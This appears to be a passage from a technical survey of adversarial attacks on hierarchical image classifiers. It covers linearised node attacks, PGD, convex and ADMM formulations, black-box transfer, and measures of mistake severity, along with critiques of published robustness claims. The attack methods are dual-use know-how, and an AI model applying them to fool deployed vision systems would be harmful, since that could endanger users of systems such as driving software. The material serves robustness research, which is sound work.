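Let g_v(x) be the log-odds at node v, meaning the logarithm of one branch's probability divided by the other's. The node takes the first branch if g_v(x) is positive and the second if it is negative, so the attacker wants to bring the value to zero and slightly past it. For a small change δ, the first-order approximation is

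g_v(x + δ) ≈ g_v(x) + ∇g_v(x) · δ

Here ∇g_v(x) is the gradient of the log-odds. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives one linear equation for δ, which many perturbations satisfy. Under the l2 norm, the smallest of them points along the gradient, since movement in any other direction uses up distance without changing the approximate log-odds:

δ_v = −g_v(x) ∇g_v(x) / ‖∇g_v(x)‖₂², with size |g_v(x)| / ‖∇g_v(x)‖₂

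The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the best step changes every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction that moves g_v(x) toward zero. That amount is |g_v(x)| / ‖∇g_v(x)‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

The attack on the tree follows from these formulas.

1. Route x through the tree and record the nodes on its path.
2. At each of these nodes, compute the log-odds, the gradient and the size of the step.
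3. Take the smallest step, lengthened by a percent or two to get past the boundary.
4. Run the tree on the result. If the class hasn't changed, repeat from the new point, adding each step to the total perturbation.

For logistic regressions the approximation is exact, and one round finds the smallest perturbation, provided no pixel leaves its permitted range. If some pixels are already black or white and cannot move further, the others must change more to compensate, and the attacker solves a small optimisation problem instead of using the formula.

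At a single node, this is DeepFool with two classes. On a flat classifier with 1,000 classes, DeepFool compares the current class with 999 others in each round, unless the attacker limits it to the few most likely. On a balanced tree over the same classes, the attack needs about ten gradients per round, although each may come from a separate network.

### The norm can decide which node to attack

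A less confident node doesn't always take a smaller perturbation to flip. For example, given a photograph of a car, the top node might assign 0.55 to vehicle and the car-or-truck node below it 0.52 to car. The top node is a logistic regression with a weight of plus or minus 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels. The car-or-truck node uses 100 pixels, with a weight of plus or minus 0.1 on each.

| Node | Log-odds | Smallest l-infinity step | Smallest l2 step |
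|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle or animal | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| Car or truck | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification can flip different nodes under different norms, even for the same photograph and tree. Under the l-infinity norm, it flips the top node and the tree classifies the car as an animal, while under the l2 norm it flips the lower node and the tree classifies the car as a truck. A report that most attacks on a tree succeed at the top node therefore needs to state the norm.

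The choice of score also affects the estimated distance. An attacker could linearise the probability instead of the log-odds and look for the step that brings the probability to one half. The two methods nearly agree when the probability is close to one half. At 0.99, however, the probability curve is almost flat, so linear extrapolation overestimates the distance about elevenfold.

Linearising the node probabilities can lead the attacker to the wrong node. Suppose one logistic-regression node has a probability of 0.99 and a log-odds gradient with an l1 norm of 100, and another has a probability of 0.90 and a norm of 20. The true l-infinity distances to the decision boundaries are 0.046 and 0.110, so the more confident node is easier to flip. Linearising the probabilities gives distances of 0.495 and 0.222, which reverses the order.

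With neural networks, even the log-odds only estimate how large a perturbation is needed to flip a node, and the estimate can be too high or too low. A node that looks hard to flip at the original photograph may become easy to flip after a few steps, because the boundary curves. It is safer to attack every node on the path separately, run each attack until it succeeds, and keep the smallest perturbation. Running the whole tree after every step also helps, since a perturbation aimed at one node may flip another first.

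An attacker with a fixed limit on perturbation size can split the problem in the same way, by running PGD once against each node on the path. Running PGD once on the sum of the node losses takes less computation but can fail where separate runs succeed. For example, lowering one node's confidence may require brightening a pixel, while lowering another's requires darkening it. PGD on the sum then compromises between the two changes and may flip neither node, even though flipping either one would be enough for the attack to succeed.

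### Gradients through a hard choice

Running a standard attack on a top-down tree as if it were one large network may give a misleading result. The tree evaluates the top model, picks a branch, and runs the model on that branch. Picking a branch is a step function, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it does not exist. The gradient of the final output therefore contains only the last model's contribution.

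For the car photograph, such an attack would get gradients only from the car-or-truck node. Under the l-infinity norm, it would need a change of 0.008, four times the 0.002 that flips the top node. An evaluator who set the limit at 0.005 would record the tree as robust on this photograph. This is gradient masking, and the routing code alone causes it, since both node classifiers have useful gradients.

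With white-box access, the remedy is to attack the nodes' own log-odds, as in the procedure above. The attacker can also replace the hard choice with a soft one by running every branch and weighting each by its probability. The attacker then differentiates the resulting class probabilities, which are the products that the product rule uses. Papernot and colleagues did something similar to attack a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the closest training example. They replaced the closest example with an average over all examples, weighted heavily towards close ones, and took the gradient of that average.

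Soft routing has two drawbacks. Top-down routing and the product rule can predict different classes, so the attacker has to check every result on the original tree. Soft routing also gives too little weight to confident nodes. In the gradient of the log of the product, each node's log-odds gradient is multiplied by one minus the probability of the branch taken. If that probability is 0.9999, the weight is 0.0001, so the node barely affects the direction of the attack, even if a small change in the input would sharply lower its log-odds.

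### Meeting several conditions at once

A targeted attack has to produce the right decision at every node on the path to the chosen class y*. For each such node u, let t_u be 1 if the path takes the first branch and −1 if it takes the second. The linearised problem is then

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to t_u (g_u(x) + ∇g_u(x) · δ) ≥ m for every node u on the path to y*

The margin m is a small positive number that keeps the result off the boundary. Each condition rules out all the perturbations on one side of a flat surface. The perturbations that satisfy every condition form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its members. The norm is a convex function, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard solvers can find it. The problem is a quadratic program under the l2 norm and a linear program under the l-infinity norm. Keeping every pixel between black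 and white adds only linear conditions, so the problem stays convex.

The untargeted problem is not convex, because the attacker may flip any one of several nodes, and a point halfway between two successful perturbations may not flip any node. The attacker can still solve it easily by treating each node separately and comparing the answers. The targeted problem cannot be split up this way, because its conditions can conflict.

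The earlier example on the plane shows that attacking the nodes one at a time can be slow. The input starts at (0.8, 0.5) and the target is D, which requires x₁ to be at most 0 and x₁ + 0.1x₂ to be above 0.2. Fixing the top node first moves the point to (0, 0.5), where the sum is 0.15 too low. The shortest step that corrects the sum leads to about (0.149, 0.515), which violates the top node's condition again. Returning to x₁ = 0 moves the point to (0, 0.515). Each round removes about 1% of the shortfall, so halving it takes 70 rounds. Solving for both conditions together gives the boundary point (0, 2) directly.

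Atia and Alkhouri (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, also formulate the attacker's problem as convex programs. They attack hierarchical classifiers that predict a broad category and then an exact class. They solve the programs with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits an optimisation problem into pieces that are easy to solve separately.

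In one common form of ADMM, each condition gets its own copy of the perturbation. In every round, each copy moves to the nearest point that satisfies its condition, and a single formula gives that point if the condition is linear. The method then combines the copies into one shared perturbation, shrinks it towards zero, and records how far each copy still differs from it. These differences accumulate and shift the copies' starting points for the next round, so a condition that the shared perturbation keeps violating has increasing influence. For a convex problem with a solution, the copies converge on the smallest perturbation that satisfies every condition. The turn-by-turn attacker has no such guarantee and may end at a perturbation that works but is larger than necessary.

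Atia and Alkhouri compare their perturbations with ones made to fool one-stage classifiers, measuring how much each reduces accuracy and how perceptible it is. Both measures are necessary because an attacker can nearly always reduce accuracy further by accepting a more visible change.

For neural networks, solving the convex program exactly doesn't guarantee a solution to the original problem, because the straight-line approximations hold only near x and a targeted perturbation may be too large for them. The usual response is to take part of the step, recompute the gradients and solve again. The program may also have no solution. If two nodes on the target path depend on the same combination of pixels and require it to move in opposite directions, no δ satisfies both approximations, although the real boundaries may curve enough for some δ to reach the required side of both.

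### Nodes with more than two branches

The calculation is different for coarse-to-fine classifiers, which usually have more than two categories at the top. A binary node has only one other branch, so flipping its decision requires meeting a single linear condition. At a node with ten branches, the attacker can switch to any of nine others, each with its own boundary, and must compute the distance to all nine boundaries and take the smallest.

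In a two-level tree with ten categories of 100 classes each, an untargeted attack compares 108 boundaries, nine at the top node and 99 at the node below. A targeted attack that moves the input to another category must meet 108 conditions at once, because the target category must outscore nine others and the target class must outscore the 99 others within it. Both counts fall between those for a balanced nested dichotomy and a flat classifier.

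Going through the alternatives one by one is a bigger computational burden for label-mapped classifiers, where the attacker may have to solve a separate targeted problem for every class outside the current category. *A Non-Targeted Attack Approach for the Coarse Misclassification Problem*, by Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, replaces these with a single problem.

### Attacking many trees together

Choosing which decisions to flip becomes difficult again with ensembles. Suppose twenty nested dichotomies vote and an attacker wants eleven of them to stop predicting the current class. There are 167,960 ways to choose the eleven trees, and within each tree the attacker also has to choose a node on the path. Once those choices are fixed, the linearised problem is convex and easy to solve, but the attacker doesn't know beforehand which choices lead to the smallest perturbation.

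*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) studies the general form of this problem with flat classifiers instead of trees. It gives an exact method, based on convex optimisation, for attacking a set of linear classifiers. It also proves that computing an optimal attack is NP-hard in general when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, even if the classifiers are binary and linear. This means that no known method solves every instance in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows.

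This worst-case hardness does not make a targeted attack on a single linear tree hard, because the target class fixes the required output at every node on its path and leaves the attacker nothing to choose. It also gives an ensemble little protection in practice, since a quick approximate attack may still work on a typical photograph. Frank and Kramer's ensembles average class probabilities instead of counting votes. If the node classifiers have useful gradients and each tree uses the product rule, the average also has a useful gradient, and an attacker can run PGD on it directly.

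### Relevance instead of gradients

An attacker can also choose pixels with a relevance map, an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to a decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces this map by passing a network's output score backwards. At each layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. In a classifier with several stages, the attacker can compute one map for the broad decision and another for the exact class, then concentrate the perturbation on the pixels that matter most to the decision under attack.

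Relevance maps help explain the result of an attack. A person can compare the map for "vehicle" before and after the perturbation and see that the wheels no longer contribute to the classification. But there is little mathematical reason to expect the maps to make the attack stronger. For a linear node, the basic rule sets a pixel's relevance to its weight times its value, while the effect of changing the pixel depends only on the weight. A black pixel has a value of zero, so it has no relevance, however large its weight. An attack that followed the relevance map would leave that pixel unchanged, even though brightening it could be the most effective change available.

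### When the nodes have no gradients

Nested dichotomies often have C4.5 trees at their nodes, so an attacker can combine attacks on the hierarchy with attacks on decision trees. Each C4.5 tree has two possible answers, and each leaf covers a box in the input space. For every node on the input's path, the attacker can find the nearest box with the opposite answer, then keep the closest of these boxes. For one nested dichotomy with top-down routing, this gives the exact smallest perturbation without any gradients.

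Exact targeted attacks on such a tree are much harder to compute, because the perturbed input has to lie in a suitable box at every node on the target path. With ten nodes and 50 suitable leaves at each, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, combinations. Most will be empty because their boxes don't overlap, and a sensible search can discard them in large groups, but the number of combinations can still grow exponentially with path length.

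An attacker can avoid the search by making the perturbation for a different model, because a perturbation made for one classifier often fools another that does the same task. Papernot and colleagues found that an ordinary decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the handwritten digits they had perturbed to fool a logistic regression. The perturbations were large, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the full brightness range.

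The same approach works with black-box access. Papernot and colleagues trained a logistic regression to imitate classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels that the services returned for 800 queries. They then computed perturbations against the imitation, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the perturbed digits and Google's misclassified 88.94%. These rates count every digit, including the roughly 8% of test images that Google's classifier misclassified without an attack.

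Neither service was known to use a tree of classes. An attacker who knows the shape of a nested dichotomy with top-down routing would learn more from each query. Every class sits at one leaf, so the returned label reveals the decision at every node on the path to that leaf. The attacker can use the same 800 answers to train a separate imitation of each node classifier, then apply the linearised attack to the imitations.

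These imitations would get worse quickly with depth. All 800 queries pass through the top node, but in a balanced tree over 1,000 classes, with queries spread evenly, about 400 reach each node on the second level and fewer than two reach each node on the tenth. A black-box attacker with few queries would therefore copy the first few decisions reasonably well but learn almost nothing about the last ones. That can be enough for an untargeted attack, but steering the input to a chosen class would take many more queries.

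## How can an attacker force a mistake about the broad category?

A coarse-level attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any class outside the input's broad category, so it is more specific than an untargeted attack but less specific than a targeted one. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) motivate such attacks with the example of a driving system. Mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese cat is hardly a problem, but mistaking it for a 120 km/h minimum speed sign could be dangerous. They compared one existing and 19 new methods for changing the category as well as the exact class.

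Most of this research is on attacks against label-mapped classifiers, so the attacker has to change the flat network's prediction to a class that the table places in another category.

### Where ordinary attacks end up

*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, by Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, measured how often an ordinary attack causes a mistake about the broad category by accident. They used two collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes in two categories, six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 categories of five. They ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD on flat networks, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Among the images that ended with the wrong class, 80.0% still had the right category on a standard CIFAR-10 network, and 36.8% did on a standard CIFAR-100 network.

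A wrong class picked at random would stay in the right category about 47% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 4% of the time on CIFAR-100. Relative to chance, the tendency for errors to land in similar classes is therefore much stronger on CIFAR-100. The attacker still does better there than on CIFAR-10, because most successful attacks change the category without being designed to. The paper's main results suggest that an even higher share do so. PGD cut the fine accuracy of a standard CIFAR-100 network to 0.01% and its coarse accuracy to 24.9%, so only about a quarter of the errors stayed in the right category.

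Mistakes on unperturbed images follow the same pattern, with 84.5% staying in the right category on CIFAR-10 and 33.7% on CIFAR-100. But untargeted PGD causes far more fine-level mistakes, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 network's coarse accuracy from 98.9% to 79.7%. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that an untargeted PGD image is as ineffective at the coarse level as an unperturbed one therefore holds only among images the network misclassifies at the fine level.

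Larger datasets show the same clustering. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied 289,244 perturbed photographs from ImageNet. They computed each perturbation against one of seven networks and kept those that also fooled another. Of the perturbed dog photographs, 84.6% were classified as another member of the dog family, which accounts for 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For the cat family, which has 13 classes, the share was 51.3%, compared with about 1% if the wrong class were chosen at random. Overall, 71% of the perturbed images were assigned to a class that was already among the network's top five for the original photograph.

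An attack that evades only the exact label may not deserve to count as a success. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), which concerns adversarial images generated from text descriptions, treats evading an exact ImageNet label as too easy a goal. Its benchmark instead requires the attack to evade a broader label, chosen using WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general to specific.

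The usual attack loss helps explain the clustering. A flat network computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. PGD typically maximises −log p(y), where y is the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the raw score of any other class j is p(j), whichever broad category j belongs to, so the attack pushes hardest on the most probable rival. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat, 0.03 for truck and 0.02 for car. Cat then receives 83% of the upward push. If the attack raises cat to 0.60 and lowers dog to 0.35, cat's share grows to 92%.

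When the highest-scoring wrong class belongs to another category, the same loss helps the attacker. For the dog leaning out of a car window, the flat classifier ranked "car" second, so an ordinary attack would probably change the category anyway.

### Trying every class outside the category

The simplest way to force a mistake about the broad category is to target classes outside it. Ma and colleagues' "worst-case attack" runs a targeted PGD attack towards each fine class outside the true category in turn, starting each time from a new random point within the permitted limit. It succeeds as soon as one run reaches its target.

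The worst-case attack reduced the coarse accuracy of standard networks to zero on both datasets. An evaluator using only untargeted PGD would have reported 79.7% for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. The gap was smaller but still large for flat networks with adversarial training. Their coarse accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.4% under untargeted PGD and 72.0% under the worst-case attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 37.8% and 24.6%.

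The attack is slow on images that resist it. CIFAR-100 has 95 classes outside any given category, and the attack makes one 200-step run for each, so an image that survives every run needs 19,000 gradient computations. The evaluation therefore used only 1,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images.

The procedure also discards some successes. If a run aims a photograph of a frog at "truck" and ends at "ship", the category is wrong, but the algorithm counts the run as a failure because it missed "truck". A later run aimed at "ship" will often succeed, so the mistake is still counted. When it doesn't, the reported accuracy is too high. The true coarse-level robustness may therefore be lower than these figures, but not higher.

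### One outside class must beat every inside class

Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael (2022), in *Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the category. Let S be the set of fine classes in the category of the original prediction, and let F be the network's raw scores. The category changes exactly when

Fⱼ(x + δ) > Fₗ(x + δ) for some class j outside S and every class l in S

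Class j only has to beat the classes in the image's true category, because the category is still wrong if another outside class scores even higher. The attacker therefore has fewer conditions to meet than in a targeted attack. On CIFAR-100, a targeted attack must make the chosen class beat 99 others, but an attack on the category only needs some outside class to beat the five classes in the true category.

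The difficulty lies in the word "some". Each choice of j gives a different set of successful perturbations, and the union of these sets is generally not convex. Once the attacker fixes j and replaces the scores with straight-line approximations, the problem becomes convex:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to (∇Fⱼ(x) − ∇Fₗ(x)) · δ ≥ Fₗ(x) − Fⱼ(x) + m for every l in S

The margin m keeps the result clear of the boundary. Alkhouri and colleagues propose several ways to deal with the choice of j.

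The exhaustive solution is to solve one such problem for every outside class and keep the smallest perturbation that works. This provably finds the optimum if each problem uses the true scores and the attacker solves it exactly. If the attacker uses linear approximations of the scores instead, that guarantee no longer holds for the real network.

A faster version first runs an ordinary untargeted attack and stops if that changes the category with a small enough perturbation. Otherwise, it ranks the classes outside the category by their scores on the original image and solves the problem only for the top few (three in the experiments), stopping early if it finds a small enough perturbation.

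The nearest-label solution considers only the outside class with the highest score, which is not always the one that needs the smallest perturbation. Suppose "dog" leads "truck" by 1.0 and "car" by 1.2, and a perturbation of l2 size 1 can close the gap to truck by 1.0 but the gap to car by 3.0. The nearest label is truck, which takes a perturbation of size 1.0, but car takes only 0.4. In a test on 1,000 images, the nearest label was the best class found by exhaustive search 788 times. That best class was among the three highest-scoring outside classes 964 times, so a shortlist of three rarely misses it.

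The reduced-set solution also takes the top few outside classes, but it puts them all into a single problem and requires each one to score higher than every class in S, although one would be enough. The extra conditions can make the smallest perturbation larger but never smaller, as the paper proves for the linearised problems.

For a shirt in the ten-class clothing dataset used in the experiments, S contains four classes and the other six are outside it. The exhaustive search solves six problems with four conditions each, the nearest-label method solves one problem with four conditions, and the reduced-set method solves one problem with twelve conditions.

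### What the solver contributes

All these methods pass their convex problems to the same solver, a form of ADMM. This version uses a slack variable for each condition, instead of a copy of the perturbation, to record by how much the perturbation satisfies that condition. In each round, the solver uses a formula to find the best perturbation for the current slack values, then recomputes those values and replaces any negative ones with zero. It accumulates the remaining mismatches as before. The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per pixel. According to the paper, the work this takes grows with the cube of the number of pixels, which would be prohibitive for large photographs, but a standard matrix identity lets the solver invert a matrix with one row and one column per condition instead.

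The basic version runs for a fixed number of rounds, ten for the clothing network. Another version stops after any round in which the perturbation changes the category and is small enough. With the shortlist method, this check helped considerably, raising the share of successful attacks and reducing the average size of the perturbation, though the running time rose from 71 to 102 seconds.

ADMM did not save time on the clothing network, where the exhaustive search took 427 seconds with ADMM and 257 with CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation tool. ADMM was much faster on a second task, recognising which of 15 known sequences had passed through an unknown filter. The exhaustive search for that task took 48 seconds with ADMM and 2,900 with a general-purpose solver.

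### Clothing that changes category

The main experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The table grouped T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts as tops, grouped sandals, sneakers and ankle boots as shoes, and gave trousers, dresses and bags a category each. Without an attack, the network was right about the fine class 90.1% of the time and about the category 97.3%.

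Alkhouri and colleagues compared the shortlist method with two ordinary attacks: a momentum attack, which takes repeated gradient steps whose directions also depend on earlier gradients, and an l2 version of PGD that increases the permitted perturbation size until the attack works. They also included the method from their earlier paper, *A Minimax Approach to Perturbation Attacks on Hierarchical Image Classifiers* (Alkhouri, Matloub and colleagues, 2020), which relies on existing targeted attacks. Their fooling ratio is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy before the attack. They measured perturbation size as the l2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, averaged over the images.

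| Attack | Fine accuracy left | Coarse-level fooling ratio | Relative l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack | 0% | 41.95% | 6.43% |
| PGD (l2) | 0.11% | 40.1% | 7.23% |
| Shortlist method with ADMM | 3.72% | 95.81% | 13.09% |
| Earlier targeted method | 0.29% | 99.7% | 18.11% |

The momentum attack made the classifier predict the wrong fine class for every picture, but the predicted broad category stayed the same for well over half of them. The shortlist method changed the predicted category for nearly all the pictures, using perturbations about twice as large.

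Because the perturbation sizes differ, this comparison doesn't show how well the momentum attack would do with a larger perturbation. Its settings allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing every pixel by that much would give a relative size of at least 30%, even on an all-white picture, so the average of 6.43% suggests that the attack stopped once the fine class had changed. An attack that continued to 13% might have changed the category more often.

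In the filter experiment, the two attacks used perturbations of similar relative size. The ordinary attack had a coarse-level fooling ratio of 54.8% with a relative size of 13.5%, while the nearest-label method reached 99.1% with 12.3%. Aiming at the category clearly helped here, although the ordinary attack was weak, taking a single step and leaving fine accuracy at 17%.

The perturbation sizes for the coarse-level attack on clothing are probably larger than necessary. The margin m is arbitrarily small in the derivation, but the experiments set it to 10 for this network. A lead of 10 in raw score makes one class about 22,000 times as probable as another. A large margin helps when the straight-line approximation is poor, because the perturbation may otherwise fall short of the real boundary, but it makes the perturbation overshoot when the approximation is good. The version with the early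 check reached a fooling ratio of 98.7% with an average size of only 11.0%.

That margin may also explain an anomaly in the paper's results. The exhaustive search should find the smallest perturbations, and according to the text it always performed best except in speed. But in the figures, the shortlist method had smaller perturbations with every solver, for example 13.0% against 16.1% with basic ADMM. The shortlist method starts with an ordinary attack, which has no margin to satisfy, so it can stop at a small perturbation that the exhaustive search misses.

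### Two goals on one network

Alkhouri and colleagues conclude that hierarchical classifiers are "inherently more robust" than one-stage classifiers, because fooling the category generally takes a larger perturbation. Their proof is short. Any perturbation that changes the category must also change the fine class, since the table always maps the same fine class to the same category. The perturbations that cause a coarse error are therefore a subset of those that cause any error, and the smallest member of a subset cannot be smaller than the smallest member of the whole set:

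smallest perturbation for any error ≤ smallest perturbation for a coarse error

The inequality is correct, but both sides refer to the same network. It compares an attacker who wants any mistake with one who wants a coarse mistake, not a hierarchical classifier with a flat one. A label-mapped classifier is a flat network plus a table that maps its labels to broad categories, so removing the table would not make it easier to get a shirt classified as a bag.

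In the example with four classes on the plane, suppose A and B form one category and C and D the other. The point (0.8, 0.5) is then 0.5 from the nearest wrong class and 0.8 from the nearest wrong category. These distances are the same for the top-down tree and for a flat classifier with the same four regions, whether or not the flat classifier has a table. With a different tree whose top boundary is at x₁ = 0.6, a perturbation of only 0.2 would cause a coarse error. That tree would still satisfy the inequality, because the smallest perturbation that causes any error would also be 0.2, but it would be less robust than the flat classifier at both levels.

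The two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the closest wrong class is in another category. This probably happens often, since the momentum attack on clothing was designed to cause any error and still changed the predicted category of about two-fifths of the pictures.

A table can also make coarse errors rarer by discarding information. If it puts all ten kinds of clothing into one category, no perturbation can fool the classifier, but the classifier is useless. Alkhouri and colleagues found that the choice of grouping affects how hard the same network is to fool. Their proof and experiments do not show that a hierarchy is more robust. That would require comparing two separately built systems on the same categories under equally strong attacks.

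### The same goal in a top-down tree

In a nested dichotomy with top-down routing, the attacker can ignore part of the path. Suppose a category's classes fill one complete branch of the tree. Once the input enters that branch, its category is settled, so only the decisions above the branch matter. By the same argument as for the whole tree, the smallest perturbation that causes a coarse error is

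R_coarse(x) = min over v in P_c(x) of r_v(x)

Here P_c(x) is the part of the path that leads to the category's branch, and r_v(x) is the robustness radius of node v. If a category's branch begins after four decisions in a balanced tree over 1,000 classes, the attacker has to consider only four nodes instead of ten. The attacker does not need to compare classes inside the category with those outside, and can use the linearised attack on the path unchanged.

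If the category is spread over several branches, the formula gives only a lower bound, as it does for a class with two leaves. For example, flipping a node that separates mammals from fish could change the prediction from dog to goldfish, which is still a pet.

Forcing a coarse error in a top-down tree can also take a smaller perturbation than a fine-level attack, which changes the exact class within the right category. This was true of the car photograph under the l-infinity norm, because the top node was the easier one to flip.

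Under the product rule, the attacker must compare classes again, because the product for a class outside the category must exceed the product for every class inside it. The program of Alkhouri and colleagues still applies, since it requires only the table, a score for each class and the gradients of the scores. Here, a class's score is the sum of the log-probabilities along the path to it. Lowering the probability of the category's branch lowers the products for all the classes inside it at once, so the conditions are less likely to conflict than in a flat network.

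### Measuring how bad the mistake is

A mistake in a two-level hierarchy is either coarse or fine, but a deeper hierarchy allows more degrees of severity. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) measures this severity on iNaturalist-H, a set of photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a biological tree. Above the species are 72 genera, 57 families, 34 orders, nine biological classes, four phyla, three kingdoms and a single root.

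The severity of a mistake is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the lowest point in the tree above both the true and the predicted species. Confusing two species of the same genus has severity 1, while confusing an animal with a plant has severity 7 because their only common ancestor is the root. The Average Mistake is the mean severity over all misclassified images. According to *Hier-COS* (2025), most prominent measures of severity still rely on this height.

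The attacks use 50 steps of PGD against a flat network and differ only in the loss they increase. Each has a setting, h, that specifies a height in the tree.

- The Lower Hierarchical Attack (LHA) compares the true species only with species at distance h or less, so it looks for mild mistakes.
- The Greater Hierarchical Attack (GHA) compares it only with species at distance h or more. At h = 1 this includes every other species, which makes it ordinary PGD.
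- The Node-based Hierarchical Attack (NHA) treats the groups at height h as the classes. It gives each group the highest raw score of any species in it, then attacks the true group.

GHA's loss leaves out the true species' close relatives, so it lowers the true species' score relative to distant species without pushing down the relatives' scores. A sibling species may then end up with the highest score, which is a mild mistake within the correct broad category. NHA avoids this because it must also lower the best-scoring sibling's score before the group's score will fall.

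For a label-mapped classifier, the highest score in a group is a more accurate choice than the group's total probability, although Jeanneret and colleagues present it as a quick approximation to that total. The category changes exactly when the highest score outside the group exceeds the highest score inside it, which is the same condition as in the program for clothing. Total probability can give the wrong category, as it does for the dog in the car.

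The supplement to *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* reports results for each height. The table below shows the results for a network trained with adversarial training but without the paper's proposed method, when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 4/255.

| Attack | Height h | Accuracy left | Average Mistake, all errors | Average Mistake, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
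| None | – | 31.40% | 3.21 | – |
| Ordinary PGD | – | 12.33% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| LHA | 1 | 14.64% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| LHA | 6 | 12.25% | 3.17 | 3.0 |
| GHA | 3 | 15.07% | 3.33 | 3.8 |
| GHA | 6 | 18.42% | 3.33 | 4.0 |
| NHA | 1 | 15.12% | 3.38 | 4.1 |
| NHA | 3 | 16.39% | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| NHA | 6 | 23.12% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

The last column is calculated from figures in the supplement, which does not report it. The network misclassified 68.6% of the images before any attack. The attacks left those images alone, so including them pulls every average towards their average severity of 3.21. For NHA at height 3, excluding those images gives (83.61 × 3.41 − 68.60 × 3.21) / 15.01, or about 4.3. Rounding in the published averages makes the values in the last column uncertain by about 0.1. They agree with the paper's comparison of successful attacks, in which NHA's mistakes were between 0.86 and 1.67 more severe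 than those of ordinary PGD.

More severe mistakes are harder to cause. Ordinary PGD made the network misclassify 61% of the images it had originally classified correctly. NHA at height 6, which aims to change the kingdom, did this for only 26%. The average severity of those mistakes was 4.6 and the minimum possible is 1, so at most about 60% of them can have had severity 7, a change of kingdom. The attack therefore changed the kingdom for at most about one in six of the originally correct images.

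By contrast, the standard networks of Ma and colleagues kept no coarse accuracy, but they had no adversarial training, the limit was twice as large, and the attack tried every outside class in turn. NHA makes a single attempt with one loss, so its failures may be due more to the limits of its search than to the robustness of the network. Running a targeted attack towards every species in the other kingdoms could find more errors.

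LHA at heights 5 and 6, which leaves out distant species, lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD did, but by less than 0.1 of a percentage point. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute this to unhelpful gradients from the distant species, though a difference this small could also be chance.

The Average Mistake depends heavily on which images the attacker may change. In another test, Jeanneret and colleagues combined NHA at height 3 with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and applied it to every image whose order the network had classified correctly, even if it had the species wrong. Accuracy was 16.65%, almost the same as with NHA alone, but the Average Mistake rose from 3.41 to 4.32. At least part of that rise comes from the attack making existing mistakes worse, which the earlier test did not allow.

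*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses a hierarchy at an earlier stage, when measuring how threatening a perturbation is. The measure takes into account the distance between classes in WordNet, so the hierarchy affects which perturbations count as large. Both approaches assume that distance in the tree reflects harm. This assumption is reasonable for cats and speed signs, but an edible mushroom and a deadly one can belong to the same genus, and confusing them would have a severity of 1.

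## Does the shape of the tree affect how easily it is fooled?

There seems to be no published experiment comparing attacks on nested dichotomies of different shapes trained on the same classes. Simple arithmetic shows how a longer path could make a tree easier to fool under top-down routing, and experiments on related systems give some indirect evidence.

### Four decisions or fifteen

For 16 classes, a balanced tree makes four decisions about every input, while a chain, which splits off one class at a time, makes between one and 15. Suppose each node withstands attacks of a given size on 98% of the inputs that reach it, whatever their class. The prediction stays the same only if every node on the path withstands the attack. If failures at different nodes are independent, this happens for 92% of inputs (0.98⁴) in the balanced tree and 74% of inputs (0.98¹⁵) on the longest path of the chain.

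If we don't assume that failures at different nodes are independent, the worst case is that no input fails at more than one node. The failure rates then add up to 8% in the balanced tree and 30% in the chain, so the balanced tree survives on at least 92% of inputs and the chain on at least 70%. In the best case, the same 2% of inputs fail at every node, and both trees survive on 98%. A blurred or unusual photograph is probably close to several boundaries at once, which would raise the real survival rates above the worst case and narrow the gap between the trees.

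The chain's 74% survival rate applies only to the two classes at the bottom. With independent failures, the chain averages 85% if all 16 classes are equally common. The first class it splits off has a survival rate of 98%, higher than any class in the balanced tree. If half of all inputs belong to that first class, a quarter to the second and so on, the chain averages 96% and beats the balanced tree. An attacker who can choose the photograph would still pick one from a class at the bottom of the chain.

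### What each node has to separate

This calculation assumes, questionably, that every node is equally hard to attack. The path to any class separates it from each of the other 15 classes exactly once. In the balanced tree, the four nodes on the path separate the class from eight, four, two and one of the others, respectively, while each of the 15 nodes on the chain's longest path separates it from only one.

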